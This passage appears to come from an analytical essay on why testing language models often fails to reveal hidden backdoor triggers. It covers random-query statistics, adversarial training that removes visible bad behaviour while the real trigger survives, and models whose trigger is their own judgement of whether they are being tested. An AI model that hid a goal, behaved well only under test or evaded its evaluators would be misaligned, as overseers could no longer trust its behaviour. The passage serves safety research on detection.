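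Suppose developers test 1,000 models with a million random queries each. In 100 of the models, they find a trigger with a density of one in 1,000, and the other 900 pass. Those 900 could all be clean, or they could all have triggers with a density of one in a trillion. If they all had such triggers, the chance that any of them would fail the test is only about 0.09%, so the results give the developers almost no reason to prefer either explanation.

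Testers found the first 100 triggers easily, but that is not evidence that triggers in general are easy to find. The 900 clean results are not evidence of hidden triggers either, so anyone who believes that some of those models have one needs another reason.

Training a model on the failures that testers find makes the selection stronger. Hubinger told The Inside View that adversarial training on one of the *Sleeper Agents* models reduced the bad behaviour on the testers' prompts from about 10% to zero, while the real trigger still worked every time.

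Experiments with planted triggers avoid part of this problem, because the researchers know about every trigger, including the ones their methods miss. The detection rates are valid only for the kinds of trigger they planted. A scanner that finds 90% of the fixed phrases in poisoned models may miss every model whose trigger is its own judgement about whether it is being tested.

Deployment can provide evidence of a hidden goal when tests have not. If the trigger comes up often in real use, so will the behaviour, and people may notice it if it is recognisable. Behaviour that occurs 50,000 times a day is hard to keep secret for a year unless each instance looks innocent. Deployment records provide much less evidence when the trigger is a key that its owner has never used, or proof that doesn't exist yet.

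Researchers can also measure the abilities that a waiting model would need, without triggering it. Li and colleagues measured one of these, evaluation awareness, in models that had shown no hidden goal. They did not measure how readily models consider whether they are being tested and act on the answer, and they describe work on measuring this as still at an early stage. That tendency matters at least as much as the ability for the kind of hidden goal that ordinary training seems most likely to produce.
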